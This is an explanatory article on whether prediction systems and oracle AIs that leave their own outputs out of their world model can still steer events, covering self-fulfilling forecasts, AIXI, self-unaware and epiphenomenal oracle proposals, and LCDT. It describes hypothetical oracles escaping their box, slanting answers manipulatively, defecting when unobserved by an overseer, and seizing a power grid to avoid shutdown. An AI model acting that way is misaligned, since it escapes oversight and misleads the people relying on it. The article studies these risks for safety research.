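# Predictors and oracles that do not model how their own outputs affect the world

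## What it means for a predictor to leave its own outputs out of its model

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended action is to answer questions. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and calls the design a regularly proposed way to make a very capable AI safe. The design appeals because a system that cannot move money, run machinery or send messages on its own can do harm only through what it tells people. Those answers can still do a lot of harm, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) warned in *Thinking inside the box* that "even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges".

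A predictor is an oracle whose answers are forecasts or probabilities. Some predictors make each forecast as though nobody would hear it. But people do hear it and act on it, so the forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens next. Researchers disagree about whether such a predictor can end up steering events, and much of the disagreement arises because words like "influence" and "optimize" have several meanings.

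### A route planner, a chess engine and a forecaster

A route planner has a map with travel times on it. This map is its world model, the internal representation it uses to work out what would happen if a driver took a given route. The planner searches by scoring many candidate routes against the map, then displays the best one. The map does not represent the display itself. This omission doesn't matter with one driver, but when forty thousand drivers follow the same advice, the quick side street fills up and the advice is wrong because people took it. The planner's output is causally inert in its world model, meaning that the model treats the output as having no effect on anything, even though it affects real traffic.

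A chess engine also searches, but it models how each candidate move changes the board and the opponent's options, and it would be useless if it didn't. Its model covers only the game, so it leaves out the possibility that the opponent gets rattled or that an operator might switch the machine off.

Now take a forecaster with readers. A company is about to launch a product, and retailers decide how much shelf space to give it. If nobody publishes a forecast, the launch succeeds with probability 0.5. If a predictor publishes a forecast p, the retailers respond to it, and the probability of success becomes

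f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The function f is the reaction function, which gives the chance of the event once the forecast is published. If the forecast is 0, retailers are frightened and the launch has a 0.3 chance of success. If the forecast is 1, the chance rises to 0.8, which is well above the 0.5 chance with no forecast but still below the forecast itself. A forecast of 0.4 happens to leave the chance at 0.5, the same as with no forecast.

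A predictor whose model assumes its outputs have no effects estimates how likely the launch would be without a forecast, and reports 0.5. The retailers read the forecast, and the true chance becomes 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The whole error of five percentage points comes from the forecast's effect on the retailers, because the predictor made no mistake about the product or the market.

Only one forecast for the launch is still correct after it is announced. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls such a forecast a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling prediction, and gives the example of a highly trusted oracle asked to predict the stock market. The launch has a single fixed point because its reaction function is a straight line with slope 0.5. Other reaction functions can have several, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats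 this as the typical case. Machine-learning researchers call a setting in which a forecast changes what it forecasts performative prediction.

The accurate forecast also has the larger effect on the launch. Publishing 0.6 raises the launch's chances ten percentage points above what they would have been with no forecast. The predictor that ignores its effect on readers publishes an inaccurate forecast, which raises the chances by only five points.

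### The reasoner outside the world

The Cartesian assumption is that a reasoner sits outside the world it reasons about. It is named after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain it with two characters in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, so she has no such function. Her action is just one more fact about that world, and because she is smaller than the world, she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head.

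Alexei's situation has an exact mathematical form called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as an ideal of general intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment, each written as a program. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length, so that simpler worlds count for more, and drops any program that contradicts what it has observed so far. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. No computer could run this calculation, so none of the computable environments AIXI considers can contain AIXI itself or a second agent of the same kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the true world does contain a second such agent, it is not among the environments AIXI considers, and theorems that assume it is included no longer apply.

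The anvil problem is the best-known illustration of what such a model leaves out. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI can model the anvil's fall and the wreckage underneath, but it cannot represent that the wreckage includes the machine doing the modelling, because its definition assumes that the best action will go on being chosen right up to the horizon. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on the subject, one speaker objects that punishing AIXI after the anvil has landed is too late. The dialogue answers with Hutter's suggestion that a human supervisor watch AIXI's decisions and lower the reward as AIXI starts to lift the anvil. Such rewards are meant to fix AIXI's behaviour without changing its beliefs. AIXI would still mistakenly believe that damage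 to its body will never corrupt its memories, even if it could predict the readings of a sensor pointed at the cells that store them.

AIXI has no way to represent itself, but it may still be able to learn quite a lot about what happens to it. It can recompute, from its observations alone, what it would have done at each past step, and compare that with what its body visibly did. If engineers tamper gently with the hardware while AIXI watches, the mismatches become a regularity of the outside world that AIXI can learn to predict and avoid. An anvil falling on the hardware would then look like a very bad case of the same thing. This matters for predictors too, since their training data may well contain their own past forecasts and what followed.

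AIXI and the launch predictor leave out different things. AIXI models the effects of its actions and chooses actions only for those effects, but it doesn't represent the machinery that produces the actions. The launch predictor also leaves out the effects of its outputs, and its only channel is the one that brings information in. AIXI's failure to represent itself is a defect that leads to the destruction of its hardware. People who favour predictors with inert outputs hope that a larger omission of the same kind will work as a safety feature.

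One reason to leave a predictor out of its own model is that including it can cause mathematical problems. Suppose a predictor knows itself well enough to be certain that it will announce 0.6. To work out what would happen if it announced 0.5 instead, using ordinary probability theory, it must divide by the probability of that announcement, which is zero, and it gets 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse failure, the five-and-ten problem. An agent that knows its own source code can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and given enough time it proves that taking the ten would bring nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because "the agent takes the ten" is false, and in logic a false statement implies anything. The agent can find this proof because of Löb's theorem, by which anyone who can prove that a statement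 would be true if it had a proof can also prove the statement itself.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as data generated by the same laws as everything else. They proved that this agent can fail to learn even a world that only echoes each action back, if an adversary picks the actions. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes this for deterministic worlds. They leave open whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. They prefer reflective AIXI, in which the agent and environment have the same computational power and can therefore each appear in a model of the other, although it too assumes unlimited computing power. So nobody has a complete theory of a reasoner inside its own world, and most designs keep the Cartesian assumption largely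 because it is what people know how to formalize.

### Selection and control

An inert-output predictor searches hard for the best forecast, which makes it sound like something that pursues goals. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argued that the word "optimizer" covers two different things, selection and control. In selection, a program tries and scores candidates over many rounds to find better ones, and only the final output counts. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has only one flight and cannot try a path and take it back. It gets feedback only from its sensors, and each correction changes which corrections remain available.

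A chess program is both a selector and a controller. It controls a real game, in which every move is final, by running a selection process over imagined games before each move. Demski treats the difference in such cases as one between map and territory. The program's quality as a selector depends on how well its choices score in the world model, and its quality as a controller depends on what then happens on the real board. The distinction is useful even though Demski offers no formal definition, finds a counterexample or borderline case for most of the criteria he tries, and ends by admitting that he is still somewhat confused.

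In the launch example, the predictor selects a number from 0 to 1 as its forecast. Its model gives the launch the same chance of success whichever number it prints, so the search cannot favour a forecast for its effect on the retailers. Within the model, the predictor is only selecting and has nothing to control, even though the real retailers respond once the forecast goes out.

Selection can also happen in the process that produces the system. Demski notes that designers may train a robot's controller against a physics simulation, whereas evolution tests genetic code in the real world by seeing what survives. Training that scores predictors against an archive of old launches resembles the simulation, while training that publishes forecasts, waits, and retrains on the results is closer to evolution. The second kind can select for things that the predictor's own model may not include.

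### Influence and steering

Arguments about predictors often conflate three facts that can be true separately: an output has effects, the system represents those effects in its world model, and the system's search or training process selects outputs for their effects.

Predictions often affect the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a roadmap for the industry, because companies expected to lose if they fell behind the predicted pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

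*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment that shows the same thing with a very simple predictor. People repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. Participants did not know that the AI's prediction was fixed, always two boxes in one condition and always one in another. Their behaviour diverged depending on which prediction they kept seeing. The AI's accuracy rose significantly where it always predicted two boxes and stayed roughly flat where it always predicted one. The AI had no model of the participants, and nothing selected its predictions for their effects, so its accuracy rose only because the participants' behaviour changed. Someone who looked only at the scores could easily have mistaken the rise for predictive skill or deliberate influence.

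A system can also represent its effects without being selected for them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which describes a design from the research organisation LawZero, allows a predictor to forecast the consequences of given actions but forbids the training process from favouring a predictor because of the effects of its deployed answers. This also rules out choosing between saved versions of the model by how accurate each proved after release. Selection can also act on effects that a system does not represent. Natural selection favoured the colours of flowers for their effect on bees, although flowers do not model anything.

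Influence is any effect an output has on the world, intended or not. Steering is the part of that influence that exists because the system, or its training process, selected outputs for their effects. Eliminating influence is impossible and would be pointless, because an oracle has no influence only if nobody reads it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* says that "the answer influencing the world is the point rather than a bug". The open question about inert-output predictors is whether they steer.

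### The robustness test

The outcome alone doesn't show whether a system steered towards it or merely influenced it, because an accidental push and a deliberate one can have the same result. A better test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system still brings about that result. Commenters on *Selection vs Control* trace the underlying idea to Alex Flint's essay "The ground of optimization", which identifies an optimizing system by what it reliably pushes the world towards, regardless of how it works inside. A thermostat passes this test because it still brings the room back to twenty degrees after someone opens a window.

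Suppose the retailers become more cautious, so that the reaction function drops to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, while the chance with no forecast stays at 0.5. Three predictors that looked similar before now behave differently.

| Predictor | Forecast and true chance before | Forecast and true chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.5, then 0.55 | 0.5, then 0.45 |
| Announces the fixed point | 0.6, then 0.6 | 0.4, then 0.4 |
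| Aims for a 0.7 chance of success | 0.8, then 0.7 | 1.0, then 0.7 |

The predictor that ignores its influence gives the same forecast as before, and the retailers' reaction determines what happens to the launch. The predictor that aims for a 0.7 chance changes its forecast by exactly as much as it needs to keep the chance there, which is steering and makes the forecast dishonest. The fixed-point predictor is harder to classify. It lets the chance fall from 0.6 to 0.4 but keeps its forecast matched to the outcome, and with only one fixed point available, it can't choose where the two match. If the reaction function had two fixed points, one at 0.2 and one at 0.9, something would have to determine which future the readers get.

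The test is based on behaviour, so a system can pass it while doing a lot of internal search. One commenter argues that search therefore shouldn't be equated with optimizing the world, since a system with an inaccurate world model may search for plans constantly without optimizing anything outside itself. Designers deliberately build this kind of inaccuracy into an inert-output predictor.

### How the dispute began

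The worry predates the current designs. In the debate that followed Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), one participant argued that an oracle would issue powerful self-fulfilling prophecies, with no regard for human values, if it were built to give the answer most likely to be correct and could foresee the effects of each possible answer. Another replied that this would require an unusual architecture, because an ordinary tool would maximize correctness without accounting for its own act of answering.

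Demski revived the argument on 15 October 2019 with a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a fictional prediction machine that might end up producing self-fulfilling prophecies. Demski had in mind a machine trained by more or less ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its error. John Maxwell (2019) replied on 17 October in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, and *Random Thoughts on Predict-O-Matic* (2019) followed a day later. Maxwell pictured a machine that models most of the world coarsely and adds detail only where it would improve its predictions. Such a machine might model itself in detail, or it might get by with a vague outside view of itself as one more thing in the world. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, explored what could go wrong with the vague kind of self-model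 and suggested that a mere belief in the existence of superb predictors could be enough to cause trouble.

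## The view that a predictor with no concept of itself will not try to steer

Maxwell's reply to Demski is an example of a more hopeful view. To steer, a system has to choose outputs for their effects, and it is hard to see how it could do that with no concept of having outputs. People who hold this view accept that a predictor will influence its readers, but they doubt that a predictor with no concept of itself would ever direct that influence toward any particular outcome.

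### A world model with no "me"

Steven Byrnes described a detailed version of this view in July 2019 in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a first attempt at original work in AI safety, offered as brainstorming. The proposal starts from a program that takes in a huge body of data, such as the whole internet, hides pieces of it, and learns to predict them from the rest. Byrnes suggested picturing a distant descendant of GPT-2, then a recent OpenAI language model, or an algorithm resembling the human neocortex. To predict well, such a program must build a rich model of the world. That model would include people, cities and computers, but the system would not identify anything in it as itself.

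If the program runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news stories that an AI project is using that machine. It won't conclude that it is that project, because its model contains nothing for the word "me" to refer to. Byrnes compared this to Hume's point about "is" and "ought", and held that no number of third-person facts adds up to a first-person perspective.

Such a system also has no model of its own input channel, so its users can't simply talk to it. Instead, ordinary software searches the world model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The result might be a story about a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y. The software writes the story to disk and stops, and people then try the combination. Asking for the most likely scenario keeps the search close to what human scientists might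 do anyway. Byrnes worried that a scenario could leave out an important detail, such as the cure setting off a plague, but expected follow-up questions to reveal the omission. The answers might be mistaken, but nothing would lead the system to slant them.

The second question is harder. By the time somebody asks about Alzheimer's disease, newspapers have widely reported that an oracle in Mexico cured cancer, so the most likely story of a cure may well begin with scientists consulting that oracle. To complete the story, the system has to predict the oracle's answer as it would any other machine's. If it predicted that the oracle was manipulative, it would output a manipulative answer as an honest prediction. Byrnes called this a "bizarrely specific modeling error" and thought it extremely unlikely, but still suggested asking for a cure found by people with no access to AI oracles. The error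 seems less bizarre given how many stories about scheming machines are on the internet.

Byrnes soon had to correct the post's third example, an imaginary computer of unlimited power running Solomonoff induction, the method of weighting programs by their length that AIXI uses. Byrnes had taken it as obvious that this computer would have no self-model. But Solomonoff induction chooses among predictive programs, and the program it chooses might contain a self-model even though the selection procedure doesn't. Byrnes added a footnote conceding that the example was wrong and the answer "not so obvious". The commenter whose criticism led to the correction agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe from this kind of trouble, but objected that nobody knows how to build one, or how to tell in advance whether a system will be one, since knowing that you affect the world often helps you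 predict it.

### Which link to cut

Byrnes's case for safety rests on the claim that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to steer. It must know what it put out, for example that it wrote a 0 into a certain register, and what followed, for example that the programmers saw the 0 and changed their behaviour. With both, it can learn which of its outputs lead to which events. For the product launch, a predictor would need to know that it printed 0.6 and that retailers who saw the 0.6 ordered more stock. If it had no idea that it was issuing a forecast, it could not use even complete knowledge of how retailers respond to forecasts.

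A commenter suggested keeping the system from learning what followed its outputs by withholding any data those outputs had affected. The commenter wasn't optimistic, having worked at an advertising company that stripped personal details from its records to meet a European legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow an anonymous record down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that cleaning the data would be very hard and preferred to keep the system from knowing its own outputs. Designers would label some variables as part of the world model and others as facts about the system's own operation, then check, ideally with a formal proof, that the two never mix. This turns the problem into one of computer security, and a quirk of hardware timing could still leak information across the boundary.

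Another commenter argued that the test should be how a system chooses its outputs, not whether it knows about itself. An agent's world model has a free slot for its own action. The agent tries different actions in that slot and picks the one whose predicted result it prefers. Storing the sentence "I am running on this computer" in a predictor's memory wouldn't give it such a slot, and a system that picks its words for their predicted consequences is an agent whether or not it holds that sentence. This seems a better statement of what the safety case needs, because it allows a predictor to hold any number of facts about itself as long as it doesn't search over its outputs and their effects. Byrnes found the argument very reasonable but was still unsure what might happen once a model-building system starts including itself in its models.

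### Evolution has no self-model either

Evolution is a difficult case for Byrnes because it shows that a process can optimize without any concept of itself. As a commenter pointed out, evolution has filled the world with organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources, and it has even become better at evolving.

Byrnes replied by distinguishing two kinds of optimization, Level-1 and Level-2. In Level-1 optimization, a useful action first happens only by chance, and the system repeats it once it has worked. Bacteria adapt this way, with DNA as the record of what worked. In Level-2 optimization, the system takes the useful action more often than chance from the beginning, because it foresaw the result. Humans do this, and Byrnes argued that the catastrophes people fear from AI need it too. Seizing a power grid to avoid being switched off takes a long series of steps that would be astronomically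 unlikely to happen by luck, and the system gets no reward along the way for getting half of them right.

On this account, foresight about the real world requires both a world model and some knowledge of how the system's own computations connect to that world. A chess program has plenty of foresight, but only about what Byrnes called "Algorithm Land", the realm of variables and functions. A brilliant chess move is just an arbitrary pattern of switching transistors in the physical world. Conversely, a sequence of memory operations that happened to send out a radio signal would be meaningless shuffling in the algorithm's terms.

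Byrnes at first ranked the self-unaware oracle below the bacteria, among systems that do self-preserving things no more often than chance. Later in the exchange, Byrnes conceded that Level-1 optimization through the real world always occurs, with or without a world model, and maintained only that it is much easier to keep under control.

Commenters tried to show that such a predictor could still be dangerous. One imagined a program whose only goal is to fill computer memory with zeros. It happens to find a security flaw, then the network, then ways to flood the network with junk, and eventually it exposes the planet to deadly radiation. The commenter admitted that this would take a lot of luck, and also recalled a more modest case, in which a program won a contest by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine ran out, although it had no access to information about them. Blind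 search clearly does find short tricks like this, but neither example shows that it can find a long plan within a timescale that matters to people.

A less dramatic worry is that people may do the selecting. If many groups run prediction projects, and some of the predictors happen to have biases that help their projects survive, then after a few years the surviving projects will tend to share those biases, although nobody planned it. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the features they like from one camera into the next, which worries nobody. But this ordinary kind of selection can still amount to steering. A forecaster that always adds ten points to its launch forecasts will raise the chance of success by five points, because the retailers' reaction has a slope of 0.5. A company that kept whichever forecaster had the most successful launches would favour inflated forecasts for their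 effects, even though nobody used foresight and the forecaster had no concept of itself.

### An oracle convinced that it is powerless

Eighteen months before Byrnes proposed keeping a true fact out of the world model, *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) proposed adding a false belief to it. In philosophy, something is epiphenomenal if it has causes but no effects. SilentCal's oracle would be certain that none of its actions could affect the world it observes or its own internal state. It would write correct answers because it values them for their own sake, without expecting them to have any effect.

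On this view, AIXI's anvil problem could be an advantage in an oracle. AIXI might destroy itself because it has no concept of itself, but an oracle has few means of doing so, and the same lack might stop it from learning to escape from its box, the restrictions that keep it from acting on the outside world.

SilentCal tested the idea on an imagined accident in which the oracle needs to do a calculation that would take too long on its hardware. By a fluke, its operations hijack a large number of computers around the world, which do the calculation and send back the result. An ordinary learner would notice what worked and do it again. The epiphenomenal oracle cannot attribute the result to its own operations, so it needs another explanation for the right answer appearing in its inputs. The closest available explanation is that a physical machine exactly like itself exists somewhere in the world.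 It would reach the same conclusion if it watched researchers working with an AI. It could deduce what hardware this machine runs on and how the machine might break out, while remaining certain that the same steps would be useless for itself. Because the machine is exactly like the oracle, it is also certain that it has no effects, and the oracle concludes that the machine is wrong.

The danger is that the oracle might cooperate with its twin. It could reason that identical machines make identical choices, so if it carries out the steps of an escape, the twin will too. Decision theorists call this acausal cooperation, because neither party affects the other. Here the oracle and the twin are the same machine, so carrying out those steps would be a real escape. SilentCal proposed that the oracle follow causal decision theory, under which an agent counts only what its action causes. The oracle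 would then want the twin to attempt a breakout but would not waste its own computing time on one. The twin would reason the same way, so neither would try. SilentCal marked this as the part that most needed further work.

The same reasoning gives a less welcome result for the oracle's answers, as the launch example shows. The oracle is certain that its own forecast p does nothing, but it sees a twin whose forecast q goes out to the retailers. It therefore puts the launch's chance of success at 0.3 + 0.5q. The twin makes the corresponding estimate, 0.3 + 0.5p. The two forecasts agree with each other's reasoning only when

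p = q = 0.6,

which is the fixed point. An oracle wholly convinced of its own irrelevance ends up making the self-fulfilling prediction. SilentCal conceded the general point, writing that both machines would choose the most accurate prediction "including self-fulfillment effects", and that the answers would need a separate safeguard. One candidate was the counterfactual oracle, a design by Stuart Armstrong that aims for the answer that would be correct if nobody read it. The two ideas would cover different risks, because the counterfactual design puts no limits on what the machine does while it is working the answer out.

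The false belief might not last. SilentCal thought it could work in a system with explicit beliefs, such as the AIXI family, but not in one that tries actions at random and repeats whatever gets results. Such a system would learn to use its influence without holding any belief about it. An oracle might also build a helper program of that type, and the flaw would then correct itself. In the comments, Matthew Barnett worried that a superintelligence with a built-in delusion could be especially harmful if it escaped. SilentCal was less troubled, since the escape of a superintelligence with sound beliefs would already be about as bad as things could get.

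### Why a predictor might have no ego by default

Both of these designs need deliberate engineering, but John Maxwell argued that ordinary machine learning already produces much the same result. When engineers give a learning algorithm data about itself, it finds patterns in that data as it would in data about the weather. Its world model may come to include a machine that makes remarkably good predictions, but it represents that machine like any other object. Maxwell compared the predictor to a student of neuroscience, who has a brain but still has to learn how brains work from observation. Similarly, if someone hid some of a trained network's weights and had the network predict them from the others, it would do terribly, because its training did not prepare it for that task. Maxwell suspected that a predictor would need special code to identify itself in its own model, and he called the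 missing ingredient an "ego".

The predictor might still find that its forecast depends most on what it will announce. To work this out, it simulates the prediction machine in its world model, and the simulated machine starts simulating a prediction machine of its own, and so on. A naive program would never finish, which would make it useless but not dangerous. A better one would stop after a while and fall back on a rough estimate from the outside.

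In the launch example, suppose that rough estimate is that the well-known forecaster will say 0.5. The predictor then puts the chance of success at 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Publishing 0.55 makes the true chance 0.575. If the predictor had gone one layer deeper, it would have published 0.575, and the true chance would have been 0.5875. Each extra layer halves the error and brings the forecast closer to the fixed point, 0.6. So even a predictor that models itself as a separate forecaster can move towards the fixed point by taking that forecaster's predictions into account.

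Maxwell claimed that the predictor won't search for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after it is published, unless somebody gives it the means. Suppose a famous stock analyst thinks Acme Corp is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, so the stock would probably no longer be overvalued by then. The analyst scraps the column and searches for one that is a fixed point. Checking the column against its own effects, discarding it and searching for a replacement are all additions to the basic job of forecasting. An ordinary predictive model takes in data, produces an output and stops. The data can't include the model's forecast, which doesn't exist yet.

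This is persuasive for a predictor that learns from a fixed archive and then stops learning. Lukas Finnveden objected that if developers instead trained a predictor on the outcomes of its live forecasts, training would favour versions that find fixed points. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, and was not the design under discussion. Evan Hubinger challenged the claim about egos more directly. He argued that training favours simple models and that a predictor without an ego would have to store the same information about its own reasoning twice.

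### A decision rule that ignores influence over people

Hubinger also helped devise a way to get some of the same safety from a system that does know about itself. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which Adam Shimi and Hubinger published in 2021, lets an agent have an accurate world model but changes what the agent considers when choosing. It starts from causal decision theory and draws the agent's world as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Before deciding, an LCDT agent (the L stands for "lonely") follows every path from its decision to another agent's decision, or to one of its own future decisions, and cuts the last arrow in each path. The agent fills each gap with a fixed prior expectation about what it will do.

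Suppose an LCDT predictor expects, on average, to publish 0.5 for the launch. It assumes that the retailers will act on that expectation whatever number it prints, so it calculates a 0.55 chance of success. It therefore has no reason to choose a number for its effect on them. After it chooses, the arrows return, and it can learn accurately how the retailers responded.

Shimi and Hubinger mainly wanted to prevent deception, which usually works by influencing what someone else decides. In one of their test problems, an agent passes through a series of checkpoints, some with an overseer and some without, and cannot tell which kind it is at. Defecting in front of an overseer earns 1 point and ends the run, while defecting unobserved earns 4. An agent that plans ahead may do better by often behaving well, in the hope of reaching an unobserved checkpoint. An LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does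 can affect the overseer, so it considers only the unobserved checkpoints and always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this behavior because an agent with bad aims then reveals them during training.

The rule has drawbacks, which they acknowledge. An LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking would change nothing. It also has to know which parts of its world model are agents. If it represents a person as interacting neurons, with no part labelled as a decision-maker, the rule has no arrow to cut and gives no protection.

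The main objection came from a commenter who imagined an LCDT agent considering whether to burn a kite that a person is flying. Burning the kite would change what the person can do next, but LCDT requires the agent to treat the person's decision as independent of its own action. The agent must therefore assume either that burning the kite has no effect or that the person may go on flying a kite that no longer exists. In the commenter's example, it could be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Almost any action changes somebody's options a little, so the agent will face this problem with nearly every action it considers.

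Hubinger was "pretty willing to bite the bullet", because the contradictions arise only at the moment of decision and so don't spoil what the agent learns. He had in mind an agent that imitates a simulated group of human advisers, a job that doesn't require influencing anybody. The commenter pointed out that an agent indifferent to its effects on people would accept any amount of harm to them in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger answered that it would do so openly during training, when developers could still correct it. That is a reasonable defence for an imitator under test, but it helps much less with a public forecaster, which affects the world only through other people's decisions.

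### Byrnes's second thoughts

Byrnes began to lose interest in self-unawareness within weeks of proposing it. In August 2019, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* replaced the original post and called the idea "entirely unnecessary". Byrnes now suspected that hiding a system's own workings from it would make it worse at modelling the world, since it is useful to know how one came to believe something. Under the new proposal, developers would instead fix the training data and its order in advance, freeze the model before using it, and ask only about worlds without advanced AI. Two weeks later, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* warned that a system trained purely to fill in missing data could start to give manipulative answers if it was used interactively and built those interactions into its world model.

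By 2021, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes regarded the term "self-awareness" as the original post's biggest mistake. Byrnes now asked whether any step of the computation happens because of its expected effects outside the algorithm, and called such steps "4th-wall-breaking", after actors who address the audience. Harmless steps would happen for the same reasons even if the computation were running in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. A predictor can know a good deal about itself and still take only harmless steps. If developers showed a network its own internal activity and had it predict that activity, the network might do so without trying to make the activity easier to predict.

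Byrnes doubted that the barrier was perfect. Some people believe the universe is a computer simulation, and a few of them presumably try to influence whoever is running it. If they were right, the people running it would see ordinary reasoning about the world suddenly turn into an attempt to influence something outside it. Byrnes was only slightly hopeful that this leap would be harder for a predictor.

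### The cost in accuracy

A predictor that ignores its influence pays for it in wrong answers, as with the five-point error in the launch forecast. In general, if an event has a chance p₀ when nobody publishes a forecast, a predictor that is right about everything except its own influence will announce p₀, and its error will be

f(p₀) − p₀,

which is also the amount by which the forecast changed the outcome. Suppose that a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month, and that an official forecast of 5% would frighten enough depositors to raise the chance to 60%. The predictor would be wrong by 55 points, and better data about the bank's loans would not help. Forecasts that nobody acts on escape the problem entirely, while those that people rely on most suffer most from it.

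The errors can also get into what the predictor learns. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a model that continually predicts stock prices while people secretly watch its expectations. They buy when it expects a price to rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it expects a fall, because they don't like betting against stocks. Forecasts of a rise therefore come true more often than they otherwise would, and the model gradually stops predicting falls. Its picture of the market becomes distorted because it lacks information about one of the main causes of price changes.

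Byrnes suggested three remedies. People could avoid consulting the model's expectations while it is learning, or they could keep their responses from affecting the data it learns from. Or they could tell the model what they saw and what they did in response, so that it can learn why the prices rose. This third remedy would let the model keep learning from a market that its own forecasts are moving, but it would also give the model the knowledge of its outputs and their consequences that the self-unaware design was meant to withhold.

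## The view that a capable predictor will come to model itself

Byrnes's last remedy is to tell a predictor what people did with its forecasts, because this makes it more accurate. Some researchers expect a capable predictor to work such things out on its own, since doing so would also improve its accuracy. If they are right, developers will not get a predictor with no concept of itself by default, and would have to find a way to stop it from forming one.

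These researchers expect a self-model to appear, meaning a part of the world model that represents the system itself and that the system connects to its own outputs. A predictor could store any number of facts about a forecasting machine in Mexico, but it would have a self-model only once it connected that machine's announcements with the number it was about to print. Some of the arguments below give good reason to expect a predictor to learn such facts, but much less reason to expect it to make the connection.

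### Self-knowledge as useful information

The simplest argument is that knowing you affect the world helps you predict it. A commenter raised this objection to *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* and thought that two of Byrnes's examples, a descendant of GPT-2 and an algorithm resembling the neocortex, could easily turn out to be self-aware. To the commenter, the second sounded like a description of human beings, who are self-aware.

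Byrnes replied that a system doesn't need a perfect model of itself to be self-aware, since people don't have one either. It needs only to believe that it is a predictive world model, probably running on some hardware somewhere. That belief is true, and a system that held it could start searching the news for AI projects to find out which hardware it was running on. Byrnes hoped that developers could avoid even this limited self-awareness by running a well-understood search over a vast but finite set of predictive programs and keeping the one that best fits the internet. That program might not understand what it was doing.

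Developers write only the search procedure, which then picks the program. If a belief about itself makes one program slightly more accurate than its rivals, the search will tend to keep that program. Byrnes gave a small example in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. If a computer takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0, a learning algorithm with access to the timings will learn to guess hidden bits from them. Byrnes thought that ordinary security practice could close such leaks, which is plausible for memory timings but much less plausible for a famous forecaster's effects on the events it forecasts.

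The launch example shows roughly how much accuracy a predictor could gain by using published forecasts. Suppose an archive records a thousand similar launches, each with the forecast that retailers read beforehand, and these forecasts range from 0.2 to 0.9. Under the reaction function f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the true chances range from 0.4 to 0.75. A predictor that ignored the forecasts would miss all of that variation, so training on the archive would teach it to use them. But it would not need to learn who published them, because the best prediction would be the same if a bank or a magazine had supplied the numbers.

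For a new launch, that entry in the archive is still blank. The predictor has to guess what the forecaster will announce. If its guess is g, it announces 0.3 + 0.5g, and the gap between the true chance and its announcement is

0.25 × (0.6 − g).

A guess of 0.5 therefore gives an error of 2.5 percentage points, half that of a predictor that ignores the retailers. A guess of 0.58 gives an error of half a point. Recognizing itself as the forecaster could remove only the small error that remains. In a market like this one, a predictor gains much more accuracy from learning about forecasters than from learning which one it is.

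The weak reason becomes stronger when readers react more strongly to the forecast. For a reaction function with slope s, the error is s(1 − s) times the distance between the guess and the fixed point. If each extra percentage point in an official forecast made a bank's failure two points more likely, a guess ten points from the fixed point would make the announced forecast wrong by twenty points.

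A self-model might also help with predicting other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, which it calls self-prediction. What such an agent learns about its own behaviour is evidence about other agents, and vice versa. A forecaster could then use its knowledge of itself to predict rival forecasters, even if nobody read its own forecasts. These agents were designed to predict themselves, so the work supports the claim that self-models are useful but does not show whether training would produce one without that design.

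### Reusing the prediction machinery

Evan Hubinger objected to Maxwell that a predictor without an ego would store the same information twice. If the training data contain so much about a predictor that it has to form some model of itself, one copy is in the machinery that makes its predictions, and the other is in the part of its world model that describes a machine making predictions. A network that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, so training should favour it. Hubinger said that this sharing is what Maxwell had called an "ego".

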